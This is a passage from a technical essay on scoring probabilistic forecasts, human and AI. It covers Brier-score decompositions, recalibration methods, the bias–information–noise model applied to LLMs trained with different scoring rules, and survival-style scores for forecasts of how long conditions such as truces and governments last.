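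Narrow bins, by contrast, overstate miscalibration. With one forecast per bin, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, so the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration and discrimination looks perfect. Even with ten bins and 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a measured miscalibration of about 0.01 on average, if o(1 − o) averages 0.2. The estimate for Claude Opus on the later Polymarket questions is only slightly higher, but with about 1,500 questions, chance would contribute only about 0.001.

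The number of bins matters in practice too. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequency against forecast probability, for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The diagrams with nine, ten and eleven equal bins looked drastically different. The one with ten had a sharp spike near 0.25, caused by a bin with few forecasts in it.

Their alternative is isotonic regression, which assumes only that events don't become less frequent as forecasts rise. The procedure sorts the outcomes by forecast and starts with each as its own block. Whenever a block has a lower event frequency than the one before it, the procedure merges the two, until the frequencies never fall. The final blocks serve as bins, but nobody has to choose them. In the European weather centre's rain forecasts for Niamey, one block covered forecasts from about 17% to 38%, where it rained 12.5%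 of the time, and another covered forecasts from about 40% to 81%, where it rained 48% of the time. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) also states Murphy's identity in this form, without bins.

Isotonic regression can't represent a forecaster who has things backwards. In the table it merges the two forecast values into one block and so misses the discrimination. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, likewise warns that the method is sub-optimal when the true relationship isn't monotone. Such cases are probably rare among competent forecasters, and overfitting is a more common worry. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, argue that isotonic fits follow chance patterns in small samples, which biases the results most when forecasts are close to calibrated. They fit a straight line instead. A line has only two parameters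 to estimate, but it misses curvature unless the evaluator adds further terms. (It gets the table's example exactly right only because two points always lie on a line.)

Isotonic and linear recalibration both guarantee that the estimated parts are never negative, provided that the evaluator fits them with the same score used in the split. Both methods can leave the forecasts unchanged or replace them all with a constant, so the best fit can't score worse than the original forecasts or the base rate on the same data. Logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, generally can't leave forecasts unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that the parts are nonnegative.

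### Where mean bias sits inside miscalibration

Miscalibration is a sum of squares and so has no sign, but part of it comes from mean bias. Write F for a forecast and C for its recalibrated value. Under the Brier score, miscalibration is the average of (F − C)². The recalibrated values average to the observed frequency, so the average of F − C is the mean bias. Therefore

miscalibration = (mean bias)² + variance of (F − C)

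Dimitriadis and Puke call these parts unconditional and conditional miscalibration, terms they take from *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021). Subtracting the mean bias from every forecast removes the unconditional part and leaves the conditional part unchanged.

A regression shows what kind of error the conditional part contains. In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed fitting the line

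outcome = intercept + slope × forecast

and testing whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, as they would be for a calibrated forecaster. If the true relationship is a straight line, the conditional part equals (1 − slope)² times the variance of the forecasts. For the four forecasters, this gives:

| Forecaster | Mean bias | Intercept | Slope | (Mean bias)² | Conditional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
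| Calibrated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Too extreme | 0 | +0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Too high | +0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Too low | −0.2 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |

The three faulty forecasters had the same Brier score, ECE and AUROC, but intercept and slope distinguish them. A slope below 1 usually means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 usually means they are not extreme enough. Random scatter in the forecasts also lowers the slope. Separating scatter from other faults requires another model, such as the bias–information–noise model used in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026).

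The intercept is easy to mistake for the mean bias. It equals (1 − slope) × average forecast − mean bias. When the slope is 1, this is the mean bias with the sign reversed, because the intercept is then the amount to add to the forecasts to correct them. The "too extreme" forecaster has an intercept of +0.25 but no mean bias. An evaluator who wants to measure optimism should therefore report the mean bias itself.

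Yates's covariance split, from 1982, gives squared mean bias its own term and needs neither bins nor a recalibration curve:

Brier score = variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes − 2 × covariance + (mean bias)²

Yates's formula penalizes variance in the forecasts, which Yates acknowledged is awkward because a forecaster can eliminate that variance only by giving the same answer every time. Hebling Vieira rearranges the formula into three terms that can't be negative. The first, (σ_F − σ_Y)², compares the spread of the forecasts and outcomes, where σ_F and σ_Y are their standard deviations. The second, 2(σ_F σ_Y − covariance), is zero when forecasts and outcomes are perfectly correlated. The third is (mean bias)².

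All three terms are zero only for a forecaster who is certain and right every time, which makes the spread term a poor test of overconfidence. For the calibrated forecaster on the twenty questions, σ_F is 0.2 and σ_Y is 0.5, so the spread term is 0.09. For the "too extreme" forecaster, σ_F is 0.4 and the term is 0.01, which is better because its forecasts vary almost as much as the outcomes do. Yates's split isolates mean bias well, but it doesn't separate miscalibration from discrimination.

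### Three diagnoses of the same forecaster

We can apply these tools to the forecaster who assumes a six-month half-life for conditions whose true half-lives are three months (group A) and twelve months (group B).

At six months, every forecast is 0.5 and 47.9% of the conditions still hold. The mean bias is therefore 0.021, and miscalibration is its square, about 0.0005. Discrimination is zero because the forecasts are all the same. An evaluator would conclude that the forecaster is nearly calibrated but has no information about which conditions will last.

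Another evaluator scores the groups separately. The errors are +0.25 on A and −0.207 on B, so miscalibration is the average of their squares, 0.053. This is more than a hundred times the pooled value, and it consists entirely of the two groups' opposite biases. With the logarithmic score, miscalibration is 0.0009 for the pool and 0.11 by group.

A third evaluator pools the groups again but includes forecasts for three, six and twelve months. Events forecast at 0.707, 0.5 and 0.25 now occur with frequencies of 0.670, 0.479 and 0.281. The regression has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of 0.064, and the mean bias is only +0.009. Because the high forecasts are too high and the low ones too low, the evaluator would naturally conclude that the forecasts are overconfident.

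| Horizons and grouping | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, pooled | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 6 months, by group | 0.0527 | 0.0522 | 0.250 |
| 3, 6 and 12 months, pooled | 0.0009 | 0.0252 | 0.225 |
| 3, 6 and 12 months, by group | 0.0440 | 0.0683 | 0.225 |

(Uncertainty is 0.2495 in every row.)

The forecaster appears overconfident because the decay curves cross. Its high forecasts are for short horizons, where it over-predicts persistence, and its low forecasts are for long horizons, where it under-predicts persistence. An evaluator who asked only about one-month and three-month horizons would find a slope of 1.08 and might call the same forecaster too cautious.

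Separate regressions give an intercept of −0.19 and a slope of 0.95 for group A, and an intercept of +0.32 and a slope of 0.75 for group B. The fitted line for B lies above every forecast the forecaster made, so all of them were too low, by 0.197 on average. This is true even though a slope of 0.75 would normally suggest forecasts that are too extreme. The intercept of +0.32 overstates the error because it is the fitted value at a forecast of zero, which the forecaster never gave.

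The discrimination figures are also easy to misread. In the pooled test over three horizons, discrimination is 0.025 only because the forecaster correctly gives conditions a lower probability of holding at later dates. It still can't distinguish durable conditions from fragile ones. In the six-month test by group, the 0.052 comes entirely from the evaluator's labelling of the groups, since the forecaster gave both the same probability.

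Splitting the score into two parts avoids this false credit. Foster and Hart prove that any proper score, measured against a perfect forecast, equals a calibration term plus a "refinement" term, even when the evaluator's bins are finer than the forecasts. Refinement is the best score a forecaster could get if limited to one probability per bin. With the groups as bins, the six-month calibration term is 0.053 and refinement is 0.197, for a total of 0.25.

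### Why all three are right

Calibration compares a forecast with the frequency of the event among similar questions, and each evaluator chose a different set of similar questions. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, make this dependence explicit. Let C again be the frequency of the event among questions with the same forecast, and let Q be the event's probability given everything the evaluator can observe about the question, including its group. For the Brier score,

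Brier score = average of (F − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

The middle term is the grouping loss, which arises when questions with different true probabilities receive the same forecast. Calibration curves can't show it, because they plot only F against C. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, half the events have a 0.9 chance and half a 0.1 chance, and the forecaster always says 0.5. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but grouping loss makes up 0.16 of the 0.25 Brier score.

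For the half-life example at six months, the terms are 0.0005, 0.0522 and 0.1973. The first evaluator counted only the 0.0005 as miscalibration. The second also counted the grouping loss of 0.0522, which gave 0.0527. The total of the three terms is the same either way, but how much of it counts as miscalibration depends on which comparison the evaluator makes.

The more useful reading depends on what the evaluator wants to fix. The forecaster in the example makes errors because it lacks the information to tell the groups apart. Someone who relies on its forecasts about truces still gets forecasts that are too high. If the question text had labeled each condition as a truce or a government, the forecaster would have had the information and failed to use it.

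Recalibration won't help much in either case. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that adjusting forecasts based only on their original values can reduce the miscalibration term but not the grouping loss. In the test over three horizons, the fitted line would improve the Brier score by less than 0.001. It would also move some forecasts further from the true values. For group A, the twelve-month forecast would rise from 0.25 to 0.28, when the true value is 0.06. For group B, the three-month forecast would fall from 0.71 to 0.66, when the true value is 0.84.

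The same reasoning explains another of the paper's results, that the average of calibrated forecasters can be miscalibrated. Suppose an event happens only if two coins both land heads. One forecaster sees the first coin and another sees the second, and each says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Both forecasters are calibrated, but their average isn't. It is 0.5 when both coins land heads, which makes the event certain, and 0.25 when only one does, which makes the event impossible.

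Grouping loss is difficult to measure on real questions because nobody knows Q. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model as a stand-in, but the estimate is then only as good as that model. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates a lower bound instead. Any division of questions with the same forecast into groups reveals some of the variation in Q among them, and a finer division might reveal more. The paper corrects the simplest estimate of the bound, which is too high on average, and also accounts for the grouping loss created by binning the forecasts.

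An evaluator can also require calibration within named subgroups from the start. Computer scientists call this multicalibration when it applies to many, possibly overlapping, subgroups at once. The half-life forecaster fails this standard at every horizon, including 8.3 months, where the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated. Checking more subgroups takes more questions. Two hundred are enough to check two subgroups with errors this large, but twenty subgroups would have only ten questions each. Dimitriadis and Puke's method offers a version that needs fewer questions, because the evaluator can add variables such as the type of condition to the recalibration regression.

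Forecasts of the kind used in bank regulation can pass one calibration test and fail a stricter one. Dimitriadis and Puke examined daily forecasts of the loss on US share futures that should be exceeded on 5% of days. When the forecasts came from a simple method based on the previous 250 trading days, losses exceeded them on 5.2% of days, and the method easily passed a test of the overall frequency (p = 0.70). It failed a test that also took account of whether the previous day's loss had exceeded the forecast (p = 0.006), because the excesses tended to cluster.

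### When better calibration means worse forecasts

Low miscalibration is worth little if a forecaster achieves it by discarding information. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a 2022 study by Gupta and Ramdas, who had judged recalibration methods for image classifiers by calibration error alone. Their preferred method, histogram binning, replaces every probability in a bin with the bin's observed frequency. They applied it to each class of image separately and didn't rescale the results to add up to 1. Resin applied the three-part split to the same predictions, from seven models on two standard sets of images. The scores below are averages over the models, multiplied by 100:

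| Images and method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, histogram binning | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed isotonic | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100, histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
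| CIFAR-100, smoothed isotonic | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning cut miscalibration by at least 85%, but it more than doubled the Brier score because it gave many different predictions the same probability. The smoothed isotonic version, whose probabilities Resin rescaled to add up to 1, keeps most predictions distinct by interpolating between blocks, and it had the best Brier score on both sets. These are image classifiers with plenty of data for recalibration, so the effects may differ in size for forecasts of world events, but any method that merges forecasts can lose discrimination there too.

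Dimitriadis and Puke found a similar conflict among financial risk models. They compared three methods of forecasting the loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. A Mincer–Zarnowitz-type test rejected the calibration of two but not of the simple 250-day method, which had by far the worst score, 5.11 compared with 4.02 for a model that used prices from within each day (lower is better). A regulator who looked only at calibration would therefore approve the worse forecasts. The better model had more miscalibration, 0.27 compared with 0.08, but much more discrimination, 1.83 compared with 0.54.

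Until recently, evaluators had no general test of whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or in discrimination. Dimitriadis and Puke's main contribution is such a test, based on linear recalibration. Neither component can be negative, so if a forecaster's true miscalibration is zero, the estimate can only be too high and its distribution is skewed. If true miscalibration is well above zero, the estimate is roughly normally distributed. The evaluator doesn't know which case applies, so the test combines p-values from both, which makes it cautious. In simulations with 500 forecasts, it generally rejected true null hypotheses no more often than intended. When two forecasters differed in only one component, it still detected the difference more often than the standard Diebold–Mariano test, which compares total scores.

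The inflation forecasts in the same paper show why this matters. Professional forecasters and ordinary consumers predicted US inflation a year ahead in 154 quarterly surveys between 1982 and 2020. The professionals had a better average score, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The two groups' calibration was similar, but the professionals' forecasts discriminated significantly better (p = 0.037), and the consumers' forecasts showed no detectable discrimination.

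The method covers probabilities of yes-or-no events, so evaluators could use it to compare AI forecasters. It allows outcomes to depend on one another only if the dependence fades as they get further apart in the sequence. Fifty questions that all depend on the same election result would break that assumption, and the test would then count one surprising result as fifty separate surprises.

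## What does separating bias, information and noise add?

Random scatter in a forecaster's answers makes them too extreme and makes their ranking of events less accurate, so it worsens both miscalibration and discrimination in Murphy's split. The bias–information–noise model has a separate term for this scatter. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to explain why some people did better than others in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community.

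They illustrate the three parts with the event used earlier, two fair coins both landing heads. A forecaster that sees only the first coin says 0.5 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. These forecasts average 0.25, the true base rate, and vary only because of information. A biased forecaster sees the same coin but thinks each coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, so it says 0.6 or 0, and its average of 0.3 is too high. A noisy forecaster sees the first coin and an unrelated one, and mistakes them for the two that count, so it says 1 if both land heads and 0 otherwise. Its forecasts still average 0.25, but their variance is 0.1875 and their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625. The difference, 0.125, is noise.

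### The hidden variables

In the model, a hidden number Z* sums up everything relevant to a real event's outcome, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* has a normal distribution with mean μ* and variance 1, so the base rate is Φ(μ*), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For example, a base rate of 20% means a μ* of −0.84.

The forecaster can't see Z* and relies on a signal Z, which is also normally distributed. Three parameters describe the signal:

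- latent bias: μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information: γ = covariance of Z and Z*, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect foresight)
- noise: δ = variance of Z − γ

The forecaster then turns its signal into a probability:

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

This formula is correct for a forecaster with no bias or noise, because Z* then equals Z on average, with a remaining variance of 1 − γ. The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, so they all use this formula. Without that assumption, nobody could estimate the parameters. A forecaster who knew about its bias and noise and corrected for them would produce the same forecasts as an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with information γ²/(γ + δ).

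For a single forecaster, four observable quantities determine the four unknowns. The frequency of events gives μ*. The other three unknowns come from converting each forecast p back to the normal scale, then taking the forecasts' average, variance and covariance with the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, treating all parameter values as equally likely at first and then using simulation to draw thousands of values consistent with the data. From these draws, they estimate the uncertainty in each parameter and the probability that one group of forecasters has less noise than another.

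### From parameters to shares of the Brier score

The parameters imply an expected Brier score, so an evaluator can change one group's parameters to another's and see how much the score improves. The improvement from each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose events happen half the time and a forecaster with no information and unlimited noise says 0 or 1 at random, for a Brier score of 0.5. Giving the forecaster perfect information first changes nothing, because the forecasts are still random, and removing the noise then improves the score by 0.5. In the opposite order, each step improves it by 0.25. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. In this example, noise accounts for 0.375 of the improvement and information for 0.125.

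The study compared ordinary forecasters in the tournament with "superforecasters", the top 2% from the previous year, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. It recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo.

| Group | Latent bias | Information | Noise | Observed Brier score | Brier score implied by the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | +0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
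| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Relative to the untrained group's expected score, lower noise accounted for an improvement of 23.5%, lower bias for 15.0% and more information for 8.1%. Training meant to correct biases also worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

The last column comes from putting the published average estimates into the model's formula. Both implied scores are about 0.05 too high, but the difference between them matches the observed 0.11. The model therefore seems more trustworthy for comparing two groups than for splitting one group's score into parts.

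Latent bias also differs from mean bias. In the model, the average forecast is Φ((μ* + μ)/√(1 + δ)), so noise moves it towards 0.5. About 20% of the events happened, and the estimates imply an average forecast of 0.37 for the untrained group. With the same noise but no latent bias, the average would still be 0.28. A forecaster with no latent bias could therefore have a mean bias of +0.08.

### One model trained with five scoring rules

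Two of the model's creators, Satopää and Philip Tetlock, applied it to AI with Benjamin Turtel and colleagues at the company Lightning Rod Labs. Proper scoring rules penalise particular mistakes differently, so in their August 2026 paper, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, they examine whether the rule used as the training reward affects the kind of errors an LLM makes.

The team started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained five versions on the same 7,076 questions about news events, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. For each question, the model received only news from before the forecast date and generated eight answers. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the eight and lowered the probability of those that scored below it. Each version used a different reward: the logarithmic score, the Brier score, the spherical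 score or one of two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 0.5.

The team then tested each version on 965 other questions, with five answers to each. The last three columns show how much each component improved the expected Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Bias | Information | Noise |
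|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

A constant forecast at the test set's base rate of 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. All five versions beat the base model by more than chance would explain, and for each one, reduced bias contributed the most to the improvement or very nearly tied for the most. The log-trained and Brier-trained versions have almost the same Brier score but seem to have reached it differently, one with less noise and the other with more information.

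Small entries in the last three columns mean little. The components add up to the improvement the model predicts, which is 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points less than the observed improvement in every row. Several of the noise figures are smaller than that gap. The noise figure for Beta(2,8) also changes sign when the team scores the median of the five answers instead of each answer separately.

Each row also comes from a single training run, and chance affects training, so the team repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. The ranking by Brier score reversed, averaging 0.1651 for the log-trained models and 0.1662 for the Brier-trained ones, but the difference in components persisted. Relative to log training, Brier training gained 2.5% from information but lost 2.3% to noise and 1.2% to bias. The estimated probability that Brier training gave more information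 was above 0.999.

A model's fitted information can rise without the model getting better at distinguishing events that happen from events that don't. If a forecaster with information of 0.2 and no noise stretches its forecasts away from 0.5, so that 0.7 becomes 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.2, the order of the forecasts stays the same. But the fitted information rises to 0.3 and the fitted noise rises from 0 to 0.15, because Satopää and colleagues explicitly count overconfidence as noise. The repeated runs fit this pattern. Average AUROC was 0.7395 for both rewards, but the Brier-trained models had a higher calibration error (0.066 compared with 0.043). They may simply have given more extreme forecasts. This explanation is uncertain because the team fitted the components to averages of five answers, which can rank events better than single answers do.

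Repeated answers also allow a more direct check on noise. Taking the median of five answers improved the base model's Brier score by 3.9%, the Brier-trained model's by 2.3% and the log-trained model's by 1.6%. This supports the finding that log training left the least scatter.

### Fast and slow outcomes in one fit

Satopää and colleagues assume that the base rate, latent bias, information and noise are the same for every event. The training experiment also fitted all its test questions together, regardless of horizon or subject. The assumption fails if outcomes change at different speeds. Neither paper tests this case, but the effects can be worked out from the model's structure.

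In this example, the forecaster assumes a half-life of six months for both truces and governments, but the true half-life is three months for truces and twelve for governments. The event being forecast is "still holds". The parameters below come from matching the model's averages, variances and covariances to the expected results.

| Test | Latent bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at six months | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
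| Truces at three months, governments at twelve | −0.06 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Truces only, at three months | +0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Truces only, at six months | +0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Governments only, at six months | −0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Governments only, at twelve months | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |

At six months, the opposite errors on the two groups cancel, as they did in Murphy's split, and the pooled fit shows almost no bias and no information.

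In the second test, the forecaster is asked about each group at that group's own half-life, when half of its conditions still hold. It gives the truces 0.71 and the governments 0.25. Its forecasts now vary a lot, but the variation is unrelated to the outcomes, so the model classifies it as noise. Yet the variation isn't random, because the forecaster would give the same answers every time. Its only fault is the wrong half-life. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that the noise term picks up systematic effects missing from the model. Their simulations covered outcomes that depend on one another and signals that aren't normally distributed, but they don't describe a simulation in which bias differs between types of question.

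The mistake matters because noise and bias call for different remedies. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study of human forecasts, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. An evaluator who saw noise of 0.37 might therefore ask the system the same question many times and average the answers, which would achieve nothing here. The fitted model does contain a warning sign, a parameter for how strongly forecasts of the same event depend on one another. This dependence can reflect shared irrelevant signals, according to the software guide on CRAN, the archive for the R programming language. If repeated answers agree but the estimated noise is high, the "noise" is probably a systematic error.

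Averaging forecasts from different AI systems may not help much either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If the errors are equally large, averaging three such forecasts leaves 85% of a single forecast's error variance, compared with 33% if the errors were uncorrelated. But the correlation doesn't prove that the systems share a bias. Errors on the same question are all measured against the same outcome, so even two forecasters who always state the correct base rate have perfectly correlated errors.

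### Fitting by horizon and by type of outcome

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model separately for each of the 60 days before resolution. Their results show why one bias parameter can mislead. Superforecasters' average forecast of change started above the base rate but fell below it as resolution approached, and about ten days before resolution they were more biased than ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters tried to win by forecasting 0 while surprises were still possible.

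Fitting each horizon separately would not be enough for the half-life forecaster, whose errors on truces and governments cancel even at a single horizon. The evaluator would also have to sort questions by how fast their outcomes change, before seeing the results. Each type of question needs its own base rate and its own latent bias, because latent bias is measured from the base rate. The software's manual, *Bayesian BIN (Bias, Information, Noise) Model of Forecasting*, by Satopää (2022), lists only outcomes and forecasts as data, with no field for horizon or question type, so the evaluator would have to run the software once per group.

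Each group then needs enough questions. In simulations with 100 questions and about 75 forecasters per group, the typical error in the estimated parameters was always below 0.14. The latent biases in the example, 0.55 to 0.67, are at least about four times that, so a test of that size should detect them. However, a single AI system supplies less data per question than 75 people do. The evaluator can reuse the same conditions at several horizons by fitting the model separately for each horizon. Fitting all the horizons together would break the assumption that events are independent, because a truce that has collapsed by month three has also collapsed by month six.

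A larger model could estimate everything together by letting the parameters depend on the horizon and type of question. Satopää and colleagues mention the horizon as a possible variable in a future version with separate estimates for each forecaster. The main obstacle is keeping the estimates for many forecasters logically consistent, because two people can't each hold more than half of all the information without sharing some. This would probably be less of a problem with a single AI system. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* instead adapts models from educational testing to geopolitical forecasts, allowing for questions of different difficulty and forecasts made at different times.

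In a laboratory test, the evaluator can set the true rate of change and compare it with the rate the forecaster assumes. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed language models 40 values of a random series and asked them to forecast later ones. Part of each value carried over to the next, and the forecasts revealed how much carry-over, or persistence, the model assumed. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overestimated persistence, while larger models came close to the true figure. Because the experiment covered a wide range of true persistence, the same design can also show whether a model's error depends on the true rate of change.

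## How should forecasts of things that change at different speeds be scored?

The evaluator can't set the true rate of change for real events, and a forecast for a single deadline reveals little about the rate the forecaster assumes. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 0.5 chance of lasting six months might assume a steady half-life of six months, or might believe that half of all ceasefires collapse in the first week and the rest last for decades. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs the forecaster's probabilities for more than one deadline.

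### What to ask the forecaster

The simplest approach is to ask for the probability that the ceasefire will still hold after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The evaluator can instead ask for the whole distribution over time, given as the chance that the ceasefire ends in each month. The probability that the ceasefire still holds should never rise with the horizon, and the difference between the probabilities at two dates is the chance that it ends between them.

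This works only for conditions that end once. A president's approval rating can fall below 40% and recover. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that it will be below 40% on each of two dates, the chance that it is below 40% on at least one of them could be anything from 30% to 60%. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate probabilities for each date can't answer such questions without an assumption about how the dates are related. The evaluator should ask directly for the chance that the rating falls below 40%, or ask for simulated paths of the rating over time. Two-thirds of the general-purpose time-series models the paper surveys don't produce such paths.

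Asking forecasters for the mean duration is risky when the evaluation stops at a fixed cutoff. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) proves that no score can then reliably reward an honest forecast of the mean. The mean depends on what happens after the cutoff, and two decay curves that agree until then can have very different means. Medians and other quantiles don't have this problem if the evaluator replaces any forecast or outcome beyond the cutoff with the cutoff itself before scoring.

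Even without a cutoff, the scoring rule has to match the quantity being forecast. Taggart and colleagues simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and compared a forecaster who used the correct distribution with one who had the same information but assumed that the last stage before failure would be half as long. When both reported mean durations and were scored by absolute error, the pessimistic forecaster had the lower error, 0.706 months against 0.729, but when both reported medians, the correct forecaster did, with 0.686 against 0.754. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and most durations have a median shorter than their mean, so a forecaster who reports means can improve its score by being too pessimistic.

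### Scoring the whole curve

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. Let S(t) be the forecast probability that a condition still holds at time t, and let y(t) be 1 while it holds and 0 afterwards. Then

CRPS = ∫₀^∞ (S(t) − y(t))² dt

The score is measured in units of time, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single end date with certainty, the score is the number of months between that date and the actual one. A forecaster who assumes a six-month half-life for a ceasefire that ends after four months scores 1.9 months.

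The integrated Brier score stops at a cutoff τ and takes the average instead of the total:

IBS = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (S(t) − y(t))² dt

The choice of cutoff can change which forecaster scores better. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, one forecaster had limited information about each product and used it correctly. Another had more information but assumed that the last stage would take three times as long as it does on average. The second forecaster had the better CRPS with a six-month cutoff (0.380 against 0.440) but the worse one with a twelve-month cutoff (0.943 against 0.920). The ranking reverses because the two forecasters' Brier scores, plotted by date, cross at about seven months.

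Some conditions will still hold when the evaluator stops watching, and dropping them would create a false bias. If the evaluator knows in advance that it will watch a condition until time c, the integral should stop at c whether or not the condition ends earlier. A published variant called survival-CRPS stops the integral at c only for conditions that haven't ended by then. Taggart and colleagues found that this variant ranked their pessimistic forecaster above the correct one.

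*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to score forecasts when stopping times are random and only partly known. It weights each date after a condition has ended by the probability that the evaluator would still have been watching. The score is proper if the weights are correct and if, given what the evaluator knows about each condition, stopping times don't depend on durations. The weights must not come from the forecast being scored. In the paper's simulations, some scores that took their weights from the forecast ranked the true distribution last of five.

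CRPS also gives slow outcomes more weight. If the true half-life is h and the forecaster assumes ĥ, the mistake adds this much to the expected score:

(ĥ − h)² / (2 ln 2 × (ĥ + h))

The logarithmic score treats fast and slow outcomes alike. For durations, it uses the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual ending time. The penalty for the same mistake is then ln(ĥ/h) + h/ĥ − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two half-lives. The table applies both formulas to truces with a true half-life of three months and governments with a true half-life of twelve months.

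| Assumed half-life | CRPS cost, truces | CRPS cost, governments | Logarithmic cost, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the true one | 0.72 months | 2.89 months | 0.19 |
| Half the true one | 0.36 months | 1.44 months | 0.31 |

The same proportional mistake raises CRPS four times as much for governments as for truces. In a test that mixed three-month truces with ten-year laws, the average would depend almost entirely on the laws. To weight classes equally, an evaluator can divide each class's CRPS by a typical duration for that class, which keeps the score proper if the duration is fixed in advance. CRPS penalises half-lives that are too long more heavily than those that are too short, while the logarithmic score does the reverse.

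Neither score has a sign, so neither can show whether a forecaster expects change too early or too late.

### Ranking, calibration and signed area

Medical statisticians supplement these scores with measures of particular faults. The concordance index, or c-index, measures ranking. The evaluator takes every pair of conditions for which it knows which ended first, and counts how often the forecaster expected that one to end first:

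c-index = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied forecasts) / all comparable pairs

It is the equivalent of AUROC for durations, and 0.5 means no ability to rank.

D-calibration, short for distributional calibration, tests whether the forecast probabilities fit the observed durations. For each condition i, the evaluator reads off the forecast curve at the time T_i when the condition actually ended:

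u_i = S_i(T_i)

If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth in each tenth of the range. The evaluator can check this with a chi-squared test. Low values mean the condition lasted longer than the forecaster expected. If a condition hasn't ended, the evaluator knows only that u_i is below the curve's current value, so spreads that observation evenly between 0 and that value.

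The signed area compares the average forecast curve F(t) with the observed share still holding, G(t):

signed area = ∫₀^τ (F(t) − G(t)) dt

It equals the forecast mean duration minus the true one, both restricted to the period before τ. A positive area means optimism about persistence.

The table shows the expected results for five forecasters on equal numbers of truces and governments, followed until all have ended. The "pool curve" forecaster knows the correct average curve for the whole test set and uses it as the forecast for every condition.

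| Half-lives assumed (truces, governments) | CRPS (months) | c-index | Lowest tenth of u (should be 10%) | Signed area (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 12 (correct) | 5.41 | 0.65 | 10% | 0 |
| Pool curve for both | 6.38 | 0.50 | 10% | 0 |
| 6 and 6 (shared rate) | 6.49 | 0.50 | 16% | −2.2 |
| 6 and 24 (all too long) | 7.21 | 0.65 | 1% | +10.8 |
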